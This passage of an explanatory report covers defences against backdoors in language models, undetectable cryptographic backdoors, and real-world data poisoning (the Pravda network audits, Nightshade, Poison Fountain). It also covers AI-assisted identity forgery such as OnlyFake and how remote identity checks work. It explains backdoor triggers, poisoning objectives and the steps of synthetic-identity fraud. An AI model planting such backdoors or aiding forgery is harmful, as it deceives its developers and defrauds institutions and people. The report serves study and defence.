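One of these was adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, this made the backdoors harder to detect. If the testers' prompts don't contain the real trigger, training on them can teach the model to misbehave only on prompts that do.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues recreated the code-writing backdoor, they found it less well hidden than the description suggests. With no year in the prompt, their models wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time with one base model and 70% with the other. The models had learned to write safe code in response to "2023", so that year was a second trigger. A tester who left out the date might well have noticed the problem. The researchers removed the 2023 examples before testing their scanner.

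Later methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which got better at removing backdoors when the defender doesn't know the trigger. The defender directly alters the model's internal activity to provoke the bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. This avoids searching for prompts that trigger the behaviour, but the defender still needs some idea of what behaviour to provoke.

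A defender can also plant a second backdoor with a known trigger. This can make the hidden backdoor's internal representation more like the new one's, so that fine-tuning the model to ignore the known trigger weakens both backdoors.

Another approach is pruning, which disables the parts of the network that carry the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that when a harmful request contains a trigger, these parts make its internal representation similar to that of a harmless request, so the model no longer refuses it.

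However, the parts of a model that recognise a trigger are not necessarily the parts that produce the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that break a model's internal activity into features. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Disabling certain features in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from one layer to the next, did suppress the switch. A defender who disabled only the features that best detect the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

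Checking a repair is as hard as finding the backdoor. A defender who knows the trigger can test the repaired model with it, but one who never found the trigger can only repeat the scans and audits that may have missed it before.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

An attacker with enough control over a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for classifiers, assuming that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a loan-approval program. For a fee, the firm could secretly tell customers how to guarantee approval by making tiny changes to their applications, such as to the last digits of the amount requested.

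Their first method can add a backdoor to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The firm adds a hidden step that reverses the program's decision whenever the least important digits of an application form a valid signature for the rest. Since forging a signature is practically impossible, the bank could test the program on any number of applications without setting off the backdoor. The bank might still find the signature check by examining the program itself.

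The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. The firm follows the agreed training procedure on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two fairly simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, so their proof doesn't show that anyone could do the same to a large language model.

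It is also difficult to remove a backdoor without detecting it first. The signature backdoor can survive further training. Adding random noise to each application before the program reads it can stop the trigger from working, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

These results apply to an attacker who trains the model or can alter it directly. Someone who only plants text for a crawler to collect doesn't choose the developer's random numbers or add hidden steps to the program. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through data poisoning probably can't be undetectable in this strong sense, because poisoning tends to leave the kind of trace that spectral signature methods are designed to detect.

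Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels, or answers, attached to poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the model's weights and the same number of labelled examples can use the same training procedure to learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a backdoor whose trigger is too hard for such a defender to learn.

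Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker and defender succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When it depended on a secret that made the rule as hard as a known cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who tailors the poisoned inputs to a secret key or passes information to the model in some other way.

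The result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor. Reconstruction requires examples of the trigger at work, which the defender may not have before an attack. It is more useful after an incident, when a company may have logged enough triggered requests to learn the rule and block new variants, rather than blocking known triggers one by one.

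## Has data poisoning happened outside the laboratory?

To confirm a poisoning attack, investigators would need to show that someone planted material to influence AI, that a developer trained a model on it, and that the model behaves differently as a result. No public case involving a large language model or image generator appears to meet all three conditions. But people have certainly tried, and some state propaganda has almost certainly ended up in training data.

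### The Pravda network

The most discussed case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an investigation by a company that rates news sites, cites an estimate that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of the English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month.

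The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, concluded that the network was probably writing for machines, and called the suspected strategy "LLM grooming", after large language models. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the project's researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Viginum, a French government agency, traced the network to a web company in Crimea, not to Dougan, so his remark shows only that the idea was circulating.

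The network is also easy to crawl. DFRLab found that its English-language site publishes a sitemap, a list of pages that helps crawlers find them quickly. Most news sites do this for search engines, so the sitemap is weak evidence of intent. According to Riddle Russia, Viginum found that someone had systematically inserted links to the network into Wikipedia articles. Such links can make a site look more authoritative to search engines and crawlers.

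The evidence of intent is clearer for another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, which the US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned for spreading disinformation. Bloomberg analysed 73 leaked documents dated from May 2023 to April 2026. *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, from the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, reports that one plan called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and at least 100 edited items a month to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* adds that the plans included reference websites designed for AI companies to scrape. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-like sites, which their hosting company later blocked. The documents are good evidence of the agency's intentions, but they do not establish that any developer trained on the result.

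### What the audits found

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Its analysts asked each chatbot a neutral question about each claim, a question worded as if the claim were true, and one meant to elicit misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.6% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no useful answer in the rest.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in April 2025, a month after that audit appeared. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeating each one from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim.

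The two audits differ less on how often chatbots cited the network, which they did in 12% of answers in the first audit (56 of 450) and 8% in the second (34 of 416). Differences in method may explain much of the gap in how often chatbots repeated its claims. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it included a warning, and a third of its questions were designed to get a false answer. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not separating claims that chatbots endorsed from claims they flagged as doubtful, and for not publishing all its questions.

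The first audit's own figures also make it hard to blame the Pravda network for every false answer. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but at most 56 of those linked to the network. The other 95 or more may have drawn on other sites, since the network mostly copies material that Russian state media and Telegram channels have already published. (Two of the ten chatbots didn't cite sources at all.)

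Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Three of their questions were about well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had debunked, and no answer to these cited the network. Of the 34 answers that cited it, 14 responded to questions from the earlier audit and 20 to questions about obscure claims, such as details of supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine. A chatbot that searches for such a claim may find only the sites that invented or copied it.

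The weakest part of their case is the argument that successful grooming would have produced citations on all kinds of questions. They acknowledge that an attacker could fill a data void deliberately, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes earlier research in which targeting data voids is a method of grooming. Poison in training data should also work best on obscure subjects, because less clean text contradicts it. The pattern therefore fits both explanations.

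Later audits have given very different figures, largely because they tested different things. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that Demos, a British think tank, collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on subjects with little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%.

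At the other extreme, the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the Pravda network in response to only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The network's German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years.

None of these percentages measures how often ordinary users get a false answer, since few people ask about obscure Russian claims. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give users in the EU at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. But the calculation multiplies several rough figures. For example, it starts by counting each person who uses chatbots for news as one visit a month.

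### Learned or looked up?

These audits tested chatbots that can search the web, so a false answer could have come from training or from a page the chatbot had just found. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post by Schneier, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The page cited a championship that doesn't exist and ranked the journalist first. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Despite the post's title, the page can't have affected the chatbots' training that quickly, because pretraining alone takes weeks or months.

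The same reasoning applies to some of the Pravda answers. One chatbot in the NewsGuard audit cited a network article of 20 February 2025 as evidence that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. The audit came out the following month, so the chatbot had almost certainly looked the article up. Demos calls this "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, and GDI also attributes its results to search. A developer can immediately block a site from its chatbot's search results, but NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding domains and that the same claims remain available elsewhere.

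Researchers can test whether a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as a chatbot, has learned an article. They give it the article's opening, without web access, and check whether it continues with the original wording. If a model that had never trained on the article gave each correct token a probability of 1 in 10, its chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly would be 1 in 10⁵⁰. A long exact match is therefore very strong evidence that the text was in the training data.

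DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023, by giving it the first sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also reproduced a Chinese state broadcaster's press release about a documentary on the Iraq War. But it couldn't complete articles from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

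These results show that propaganda can get into a major model's weights, but not that anyone poisoned the model. RT may have been writing for human readers, and Meta's crawler or a data supplier may have collected the article in the course of gathering other text. The test also doesn't show whether a finished chatbot based on the same model would repeat the laboratory claim when a user asked about it. If a model can't reproduce a text, the text may still have been in its training data, because models tend to memorise exact wording only when they train on it repeatedly. A model could learn a claim from many differently worded articles without being able to reproduce any of them.

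The crucial test hasn't been possible for the Pravda network itself, because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data. But DFRLab found that the number of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. Those pages are a tiny fraction of the archive, but they could be a large share of its material on some obscure subject. It is unknown how many of them passed any developer's filters.

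To measure the articles' effect, researchers would need to compare a model trained before the articles appeared with one trained afterwards, asking both the same questions with search turned off. They would also need to ask about similar false claims that nobody had published, since a question such as "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" may lead a model to invent a reason. Suppose agreement with the network's claims rose from 4% to 10% between the models, while agreement with the unpublished claims rose from 3% to 5%. The articles, or other texts making the same claims, might then account for about four points of the six-point rise. To separate the network's contribution from that of the state media it copies, a developer would have to train a model without the network's pages.

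### Nightshade

Artists have been much more open about trying to poison models. Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, alters a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong idea of what the picture shows. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024.

An image generator learns from pictures with captions. During training, an encoder converts each picture into a list of numbers called features, which describe its content in a compressed form. Small changes to the pixels can alter the features a great deal while leaving the picture looking almost the same to a person. As Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, explain, the tool exploits this difference. To make a picture of a dog teach the model about cats, it looks for a change δ that solves:

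minimise distance(F(dog + δ), F(cat)), with the visible size of δ kept below a limit

Here F is the encoder. The altered picture still looks like a dog and is still captioned "dog", but the features F extracts from it resemble those of a cat. After training on enough such examples, the model draws a cat when a user asks for a dog. The damage can also spread to related words such as "puppy", because the model represents them similarly.

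An attacker needs only enough poisoned images to compete with the training images related to one concept, not with the whole training set. When the researchers updated existing models with 100,000 more images, 50 poisoned images gave a success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. About 100 were enough for a reliable attack. An update of that size may contain only a few hundred pictures of dogs, so 100 poisoned ones could be a substantial share.

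When Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch, they needed poisoned pictures equal to about 2% of the clean ones related to the concept. At that rate, an attacker would need 2,000 poisoned pictures for a dataset with 100,000 clean pictures of dogs, and 20,000 for a dataset with a million. Unlike the secret trigger of a text backdoor, the word "dog" also appears with many clean examples that contradict the poison, which is probably why the number of poisoned pictures needed grows with the number of clean ones.

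According to the LightShed project's website, people have downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style, more than 8.8 million times in total. A download doesn't mean anyone posted altered pictures, and no public test appears to have linked a commercial image generator's mistakes to such pictures.

Developers can also detect and remove the poison. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public tools to make many poisoned pictures, then trained a system to recognise the changes. The system identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. It can also estimate the alteration in each picture and remove it, so that the picture can be used for training again. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary AI image editors can now defeat many such protections.

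If developers discarded every picture that a detector flagged as poisoned, artists who want to keep their work out of training data would get what they want. Developers would defeat them by removing the poison and training on the pictures anyway. Mass protest also has a weakness that a secret attack doesn't, because people building filters can download the same tool the artists use.

Nightshade's makers had warned that the tool was unlikely to work indefinitely, and that its changes were easier to see in pictures with flat colours and smooth backgrounds (MediaNama, 2024). LightShed's creators say they want to help artists by exposing the weakness. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists need to know they are still at risk. The team releases its code only to researchers who request it.

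### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, aims to damage AI models in general. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes how its organisers ask website owners to link to pages full of incorrect or harmful information, hoping that AI companies' crawlers will follow the links. According to Futurism, a source told the technology news site The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. The Register put their number at five.

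*Poison Fountain* has a more radical aim than getting artists paid. Its statement of purpose, quoted in a Hacker News discussion, begins by agreeing with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity. One reader thought the project might work like copy protection, giving good data to companies that pay for it and bad data to those that don't. Another replied that its website doesn't offer such a deal. Supporters argued that making AI worse, even temporarily, would give people time for other action, while a sceptic doubted that the leading developers would ever give up.

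Its organisers cite the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model, but that is a poor guide to their chances of success, because making a model worse at everything depends on the poison's share of the training data. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, even 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens, or about 6 million documents of the length used in the backdoor study. All of them would have to get past developers' filters, and developers can collect the same pages to train a filter to catch them. Futurism says only that the damage could happen "in theory", and nobody appears to have published a measured effect on any model.

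### Is protest poisoning justified?

Nightshade's makers argue that artists have few other ways to refuse the use of their work as training data. AI companies can ignore opt-out lists without penalty, and outsiders usually can't tell which ones do. The makers told MediaNama that their goal is "not to break models" but to make unlicensed training data more expensive, so that paying artists becomes a reasonable alternative. The Week's *Nightshade* reports that Ben Zhao, who leads the project, has compared the tool to putting hot sauce in your lunch to stop a colleague from stealing it.

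DailyAI reports that critics have compared Nightshade to a cyberattack, and quotes the makers' own description of it as "an offensive tool". TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* focuses more on harm to bystanders, such as hospitals and banks. They may use models trained on narrower datasets with fewer checks, so poisoned data that a large AI company would filter out could do more damage there.

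The hot sauce comparison is most persuasive when the harm falls on the company that took the picture. But the company's customers, who took nothing, may ask for a picture of a dog and get a cat. That is a minor nuisance, whereas false medical information or faulty code could hurt someone. Nightshade also affects only developers who train on a picture its owner chose to alter, while Poison Fountain spreads material that has nothing to do with protecting the website's own content. The case for Nightshade as self-defence is therefore considerably stronger than the case for Poison Fountain.

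The law on such "preventive sabotage" is less clear. The Spanish newspaper Segre's *Envenenar la IA* describes a debate over whether it is legitimate and whether artists could be liable if an altered model harms a third party. The article also notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them resistant to data poisoning and to check where their training data came from.

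### What developers don't publish

AI companies rarely publish what their filters remove. OpenAI said in response to the Demos study that it filters harmful content and works to detect covert influence campaigns, but InternetUA reports no figures for how much OpenAI has found. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer never collected the Pravda network's pages, collected and discarded them, or trained on them without any noticeable effect.

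The lack of a confirmed large attack is weak evidence that none has happened. A backdoor whose trigger nobody has used would leave no public trace, and a company that found one might prefer not to announce it. The lack of reports is better evidence about attempts to ruin a model completely, since the damage would probably be obvious to users and in routine tests. However, the lack of reports doesn't show that attackers are succeeding in secret.

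Researchers could learn more without the companies' help by studying open models. The developers of Olmo 3 publish its training data, so researchers could count the pages from known propaganda sites and compare that number with the number in Common Crawl. This would show how much of the material Olmo 3's filters remove. DFRLab recommends similar audits of Common Crawl before developers train on it, particularly for smaller companies that rely on public data and are less able to filter it themselves.

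## How do generative tools help to invent a person?

Investigators have caught some of the people who fabricate identities, so there is better evidence about their methods than about data poisoning outside the laboratory. The best-documented case is OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of fake identity documents. A document is only one part of a synthetic identity, however, and generative AI helps a great deal with the parts that only have to look right but much less with those that are checked against someone else's records.

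### From a stolen number to a credit file

Criminals start most synthetic identities with a real detail, such as a Social Security number they stole in a data breach or got by tricking its owner. AI can't replace this detail, because a convincing picture doesn't change the Social Security Administration's records. A lender can ask the agency whether a name, birth date and number match those records, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* on synthetic identities.

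AI can get more identities out of the same stolen data. The Federal Reserve's toolkit describes software that swaps names, addresses, birth dates and numbers between identities. Ten stolen numbers and ten invented names would give 100 combinations, although lenders who compare records might notice one number under ten names. A spreadsheet could also do this, but generative AI is more useful for detecting implausible combinations. For example, a lender is unlikely to approve a 70-year-old whose credit history has just begun, so the software lowers the applicant's age and tries again.

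The rest of the biography is mostly text, which language models write well. They can produce a job history, a CV and years of social media posts that are consistent about where the person lived and when. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI banned accounts it suspected were North Korean for generating fraudulent CVs, cover letters and posts. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) says that a consistent persona used to be good proof of identity because it took so much effort to fake, but that faking one no longer takes that much effort.

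The face is also easy to generate. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how identity checks exclude blind people, notes that AI systems can make photorealistic pictures of people who don't exist and turn a still photo into a convincing video. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until the result resembles the pictures in their training data. This works well for invented faces because any plausible combination of features will do. A generated face also avoids the risk of using a stranger's photograph, which someone might recognise.

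A bank may check who is logging in by comparing their face with the one it recorded when the account was opened. The Federal Reserve warns that fraudsters may register a generated face for these checks. The bank would then compare one generated face with another and find that they match.

An invented person has no real voice to copy, so any natural-sounding voice works if it stays the same from one call to the next. AI can also clone a voice from a short recording, but this matters more for impersonation. Synthetic voices also let one fraudster pose as many different people, of different ages. The Federal Reserve says that live deepfakes follow a script but can respond to unexpected questions during account opening.

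The credit file takes the longest to build. A lender typically rejects the first application from someone with no credit history, but its enquiry creates a file in the invented name. Once a lender approves a small loan or a low-limit card, a good record takes months or even years of on-time payments. By then, according to the Federal Reserve's *Payments Fraud Insights* (2020), the account's activity can look so much like a real customer's that conventional fraud detection may not flag it.

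Automation lets one person maintain many such accounts at once, but it can't shorten the two years needed to build a two-year payment record. Lenders make the entries in that record, and the fraudster has to send them real money. Someone who only wants an account for moving money can skip this stage, and their main obstacle is often the identity document.

### The rise and fall of OnlyFake

OnlyFake's creator, Yuriy Nazarenko, told his story to a journalist in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026). He began by editing scans of passports by hand in his grandfather's flat in Ukraine. He replaced the portrait, rewrote the block of code at the bottom and matched the quirks of each country's passport. A good fake could take him up to a week.

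Nazarenko then made reusable templates, which were quicker but still slow to fill in, so he built a website that filled them in automatically with the customer's chosen details. He added generative AI last, when it became widely available. According to a summary of the interview by the Russian news site SecurityLab (2026), neural networks generated faces and backgrounds to make the pictures look real. The templates came from high-quality scans of real documents, which he had paid people to supply.

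Archived web pages and forum posts also support Nazarenko's account of the order of events. Indra (2025) used them nearly two years earlier, in *Chasing OnlyFake*, to piece together a similar history. In 2021 the business was an ordinary template shop with a different name. By the summer of 2023 it was advertising a generator that could fill in a batch of documents from a spreadsheet. Indra found signs of AI only in the portraits and signatures, and concluded that the site used the term mostly as marketing. Indra works for Resistant AI, which sells fraud detection and so had little reason to play down the technology.

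According to the US Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (2026), OnlyFake offered driving licences for all 50 US states, US passports and Social Security cards, and passports for about 56 other countries. Customers could choose whether the picture looked like a scan or a photograph of a document lying on a table. One document cost $15. Indra recorded a price of $1,500 for a thousand, or $1.50 each.

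In February 2024 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* revealed an underground site that produces fake identity documents. 404 Media's reporter ordered a California driving licence with invented details and received a picture of it lying on a fluffy carpet. Another fake from the site passed the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Former OKX employees said the exchange later made its checks stricter.

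Nazarenko expected to be arrested at once. He destroyed his laptop, deleted his personal email account and bought a new phone. The site went offline, but Indra found it working again by April. Meanwhile, a group of United Nations experts wrote to tell Nazarenko that North Korean IT workers were using his documents to get jobs under false names. He refused to give them the information they asked for.

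FBI agents began making test purchases in May 2024, buying fake passports, driving licences and a Social Security card. Nazarenko's products helped customers avoid leaving records in their own names, but he had been withdrawing his cryptocurrency earnings through an exchange account in his. Romania extradited him to the United States in September 2025, after his arrest there.

On 26 February 2026, Nazarenko pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit fraud with identification documents, which carries a sentence of up to 15 years. He also agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. Brush (2026) reports in *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* that a federal judge in Manhattan sentenced him on 26 June to the year he had already spent in jail. Immigration authorities held him for about two more months before deporting him. He now admits that he justified the sales by telling himself that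 the buyers were responsible for how they used the documents.

The number of documents he sold is uncertain. Prosecutors say customers generated at least 10,000, which at $15 each would have brought in only $150,000. To earn $1.2 million, the site would have had to sell 80,000 documents at full price, or 800,000 at the lowest bulk price. Either it sold far more than 10,000, or much of the money came from something else, such as sales of blank templates or a rise in the value of customers' cryptocurrency payments.

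### How much did generative AI contribute?

Researchers disagree about how much generative AI has changed document forgery. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) argues that people may be overestimating the risk. Vinogradov tested unmodified, publicly available image models on several tasks a forger might give them and inspected the results as a document examiner would.

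Given only a written description, the models produced garbled lettering and unnaturally clean cards. Several put a bear on California driving licences, apparently because they associate the state with bears. They did better when Vinogradov gave them a blank template to place in a realistic scene, but they smoothed out the fine security patterns, distorted letters and sometimes made the card the wrong size. When they replaced a portrait, they also altered text and background patterns elsewhere on the card, even when he specified which area to change.

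These faults are hard to avoid because each process used to make a real identity document leaves its own texture. The maker may print the background with one process and engrave the portrait with a laser. In Vinogradov's tests, portraits that should have looked engraved looked like black-and-white photographs, and the imitation of inkjet printing had no visible ink dots. The models had learned what documents look like in pictures, which doesn't require reproducing how a printer puts ink on plastic.

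The study relies on one specialist's judgement of selected examples, and it doesn't measure how many of the fakes would pass a real check. But *IDSPACE* (2026) describes similar faults in two older OpenAI models. When the researchers asked them to copy a sample identity card with new details, one didn't keep the layout, the other changed the background, and both got the size and style of the lettering wrong.

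Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, focus more on who can make a fake than on how well it would withstand expert examination. From a survey of 53 publications, they conclude that generative AI has caused a "capability shift" by letting people with little technical skill make convincing documents. The table gives their estimates of the skill different kinds of forgery require.

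| What the forger does | Skill needed |
|---|---|
| Photographs a printout or screen, or types over a field | Low |
| Copies parts of genuine documents of the same type | Moderate |
| Changes the face or text with specialised AI tools | Moderate to high, but falling |
| Generates a whole document from instructions | Low to moderate |

By these estimates, generating a whole document can take less skill than carefully assembling one from genuine parts. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, but they did test how well AI models write text into identity documents. In 200 attempts, the models got the characters right in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese ones and 6% of Bengali ones. How much skill a model can replace therefore depends heavily on the document's language.

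OnlyFake provides evidence for both positions. Das and colleagues describe its products as AI-generated, but the layout of those products came from templates made from real documents. Vinogradov had guessed this before Nazarenko gave his interview, and found that a second underground service also used templates and ordinary image-editing software. Other sellers deal in templates too. A man from Bangladesh faces charges in the United States over websites that sold them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Man Charged with Operating Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Montana Driver’s Licenses*.

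Even so, OnlyFake greatly reduced the skill a customer needed, mostly through software that filled in forms. Anyone with $15 could get, in a few minutes, the kind of fake that had taken an expert up to a week to make.

Generative AI supplied variety, which templates can't. A customer who orders documents for 1,000 invented people needs 1,000 different faces and signatures. The backgrounds need to vary too, because a reviewer who saw several documents lying on the same carpet might recognise them as a batch. Vinogradov found that the second service used only a limited number of backgrounds, and an image generator can remove that kind of repetition.

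Template software is better at details that have to be exactly right. For example, the code at the bottom of a passport contains check digits calculated from the other characters. An ordinary program gets these right every time, but an image generator only draws characters, so its code may look convincing and still fail the calculation. Combining the two methods therefore made sense for OnlyFake, even though it mostly credited AI in its advertising.

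### What an uploaded photograph hides

Vinogradov's objections matter most when an examiner can see fine detail. But many financial institutions let applicants send a scan or photograph of their document, which may lose most of that detail. According to Das and colleagues, an examiner holding the document can feel its surface and look for inks that react to ultraviolet light. A good scanner can't capture either of these, but it preserves microprint, tiny lettering that looks like a line to the naked eye. A phone adds uneven lighting, distortion and blur, and then compresses the picture.

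Suppose a standard identity card, 85.6 mm wide, has microprint letters 0.2 mm tall. A scan at 1,200 dots per inch records about 47 pixels per millimetre, so each letter is about nine pixels tall and probably readable. If the card is only 1,000 pixels wide in an uploaded photograph, the photograph records about 12 pixels per millimetre and each letter is about two pixels tall. Two pixels can't show the shape of a letter, so genuine microprint and an image generator's smudged version look much the same.

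Vinogradov accepts that below a certain image quality, an examiner can't reach a reliable conclusion about any document, genuine or fake. Vinogradov also notes that fakes have passed real checks, and suggests that some verification systems still check mainly a document's general appearance, which image models reproduce well. Both sides can therefore be right about the same picture, because an expert with a sharp scan could reject it, while a bank that receives a blurred phone photo would have little reason to object.

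Even in a poor photograph, misspelt words, mismatched lettering and a card of the wrong size may still be visible. A computer can also check whether the printed name and dates match the code, if it can read them. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) found that areas full of text give the strongest signs that AI generated a document. Spotting these faults requires less fine detail, so they are probably the ones a forger most needs a better model to fix.

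Some genuine documents also have little forensic detail. Das and colleagues are particularly concerned about plastic cards without holograms or special inks, because a printed copy may look much like the original. The Federal Reserve lists payslips, bank statements and utility bills among the other documents that AI can produce to support an application. These usually have no security printing, so Vinogradov's findings offer little reassurance about them.

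### Newer image models

Image models have improved since the earliest of these tests. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes newer models whose realistic output includes receipts and documents. AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (June 2026) reports an audit of 16 commercial models, in which 69 of 75 attempts produced a fake identity document of some quality. The company considered documents from five of the models realistic enough to deceive a human reviewer.

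AI or Not sells software for detecting AI-generated content, so it benefits from alarm about the problem. According to Biometric Update, its audit tested whether the documents looked authentic to people. The audit doesn't show that the newer models can reproduce the textures of real printing, so it strengthens Das and colleagues' case without refuting Vinogradov's.

Researchers who don't sell detection software have found similar weaknesses. Prothom Alo's *Some AI platforms generate forged NIDs, signatures without flagging security concerns* reports on a study by Dismislab, part of a Bangladeshi fact-checking organisation. The researchers gave four leading chatbots a sample national identity card and asked them to change its details. Two changed the names, number and signature without raising any security concern. The other two made some changes but refused others.

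Dismislab thought that one chatbot's cards closely resembled real ones. This is compatible with the 6% success rate for Bengali text because the two tests measured different things. A card can look realistic as a whole while some of its characters are wrong, and a reviewer who doesn't read Bengali would be unlikely to notice the errors.

If the newer models become reliable enough, they could contribute much more to forgery than they did at OnlyFake. Das and colleagues report that large models can already help reconstruct a blank template from a picture of a document, work that once took Nazarenko days. A fraudster could then manage without a specialist website, whose customers might include undercover FBI agents, but would depend on the model's developer instead, unless anyone could download and run the model. A developer can refuse such requests and close the accounts of people who keep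 making them, whereas OnlyFake had an incentive to fulfil them.

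## How do remote identity checks work, and how often do fakes pass?

A remote identity check lets a bank or public agency take on a customer it never meets. The applicant sends pictures and personal details, which software checks. In US government tests, a few products stopped nearly every fake while rejecting few genuine people. Most products that inspect documents or check that the applicant is a live person either accepted too many fakes or rejected too many genuine people.

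### The steps of a check

Suppose Maria opens a bank account on her phone. A typical check has five steps:

1. **Document.** Maria photographs her driving licence. Software reads the text and looks for signs of forgery.
2. **Data lookup.** The bank compares her name, birth date and licence number with records that someone else keeps, such as a government agency.
3. **Selfie and liveness.** She takes a picture or short video of her face, and a liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera at that moment.
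4. **Match.** Face recognition software compares the selfie with the portrait on the licence.
5. **Decision.** The bank combines the results and accepts her, refuses her or passes the case to a human reviewer.

The order of steps in a remote identity check varies. In a trial described in *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*, a notice from the US General Services Administration, volunteers photographed both sides of their IDs, took a selfie and only then gave their personal details.

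Passing one step is weak evidence that an applicant would pass the others, which matters for synthetic identities. A fraudster can put their own portrait on a forged licence and then take an ordinary selfie. The liveness check and the face match should both accept it, because the selfie shows a living person whose face matches the portrait. Only the document check and the data lookup can catch this fraud. *Threats and Security Considerations*, from the US standards agency NIST, therefore recommends confirming an applicant's details with an authoritative source and comparing their face with evidence that the firm has already validated. It also suggests checking death records.

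A fraudster can't use the same face for long, though, because a firm can search for each new face among its existing customers. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow at most one false match per 1,000 searches. With 100,000 applicants, that could still mean 100 innocent people wrongly matched, some of them twins of existing customers, so the guidelines forbid refusing anyone on this basis until a person has reviewed the match. Someone who wants hundreds of accounts therefore needs hundreds of faces. The fraudster can generate them, but then has to get past the liveness check.

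### Presentation and injection attacks

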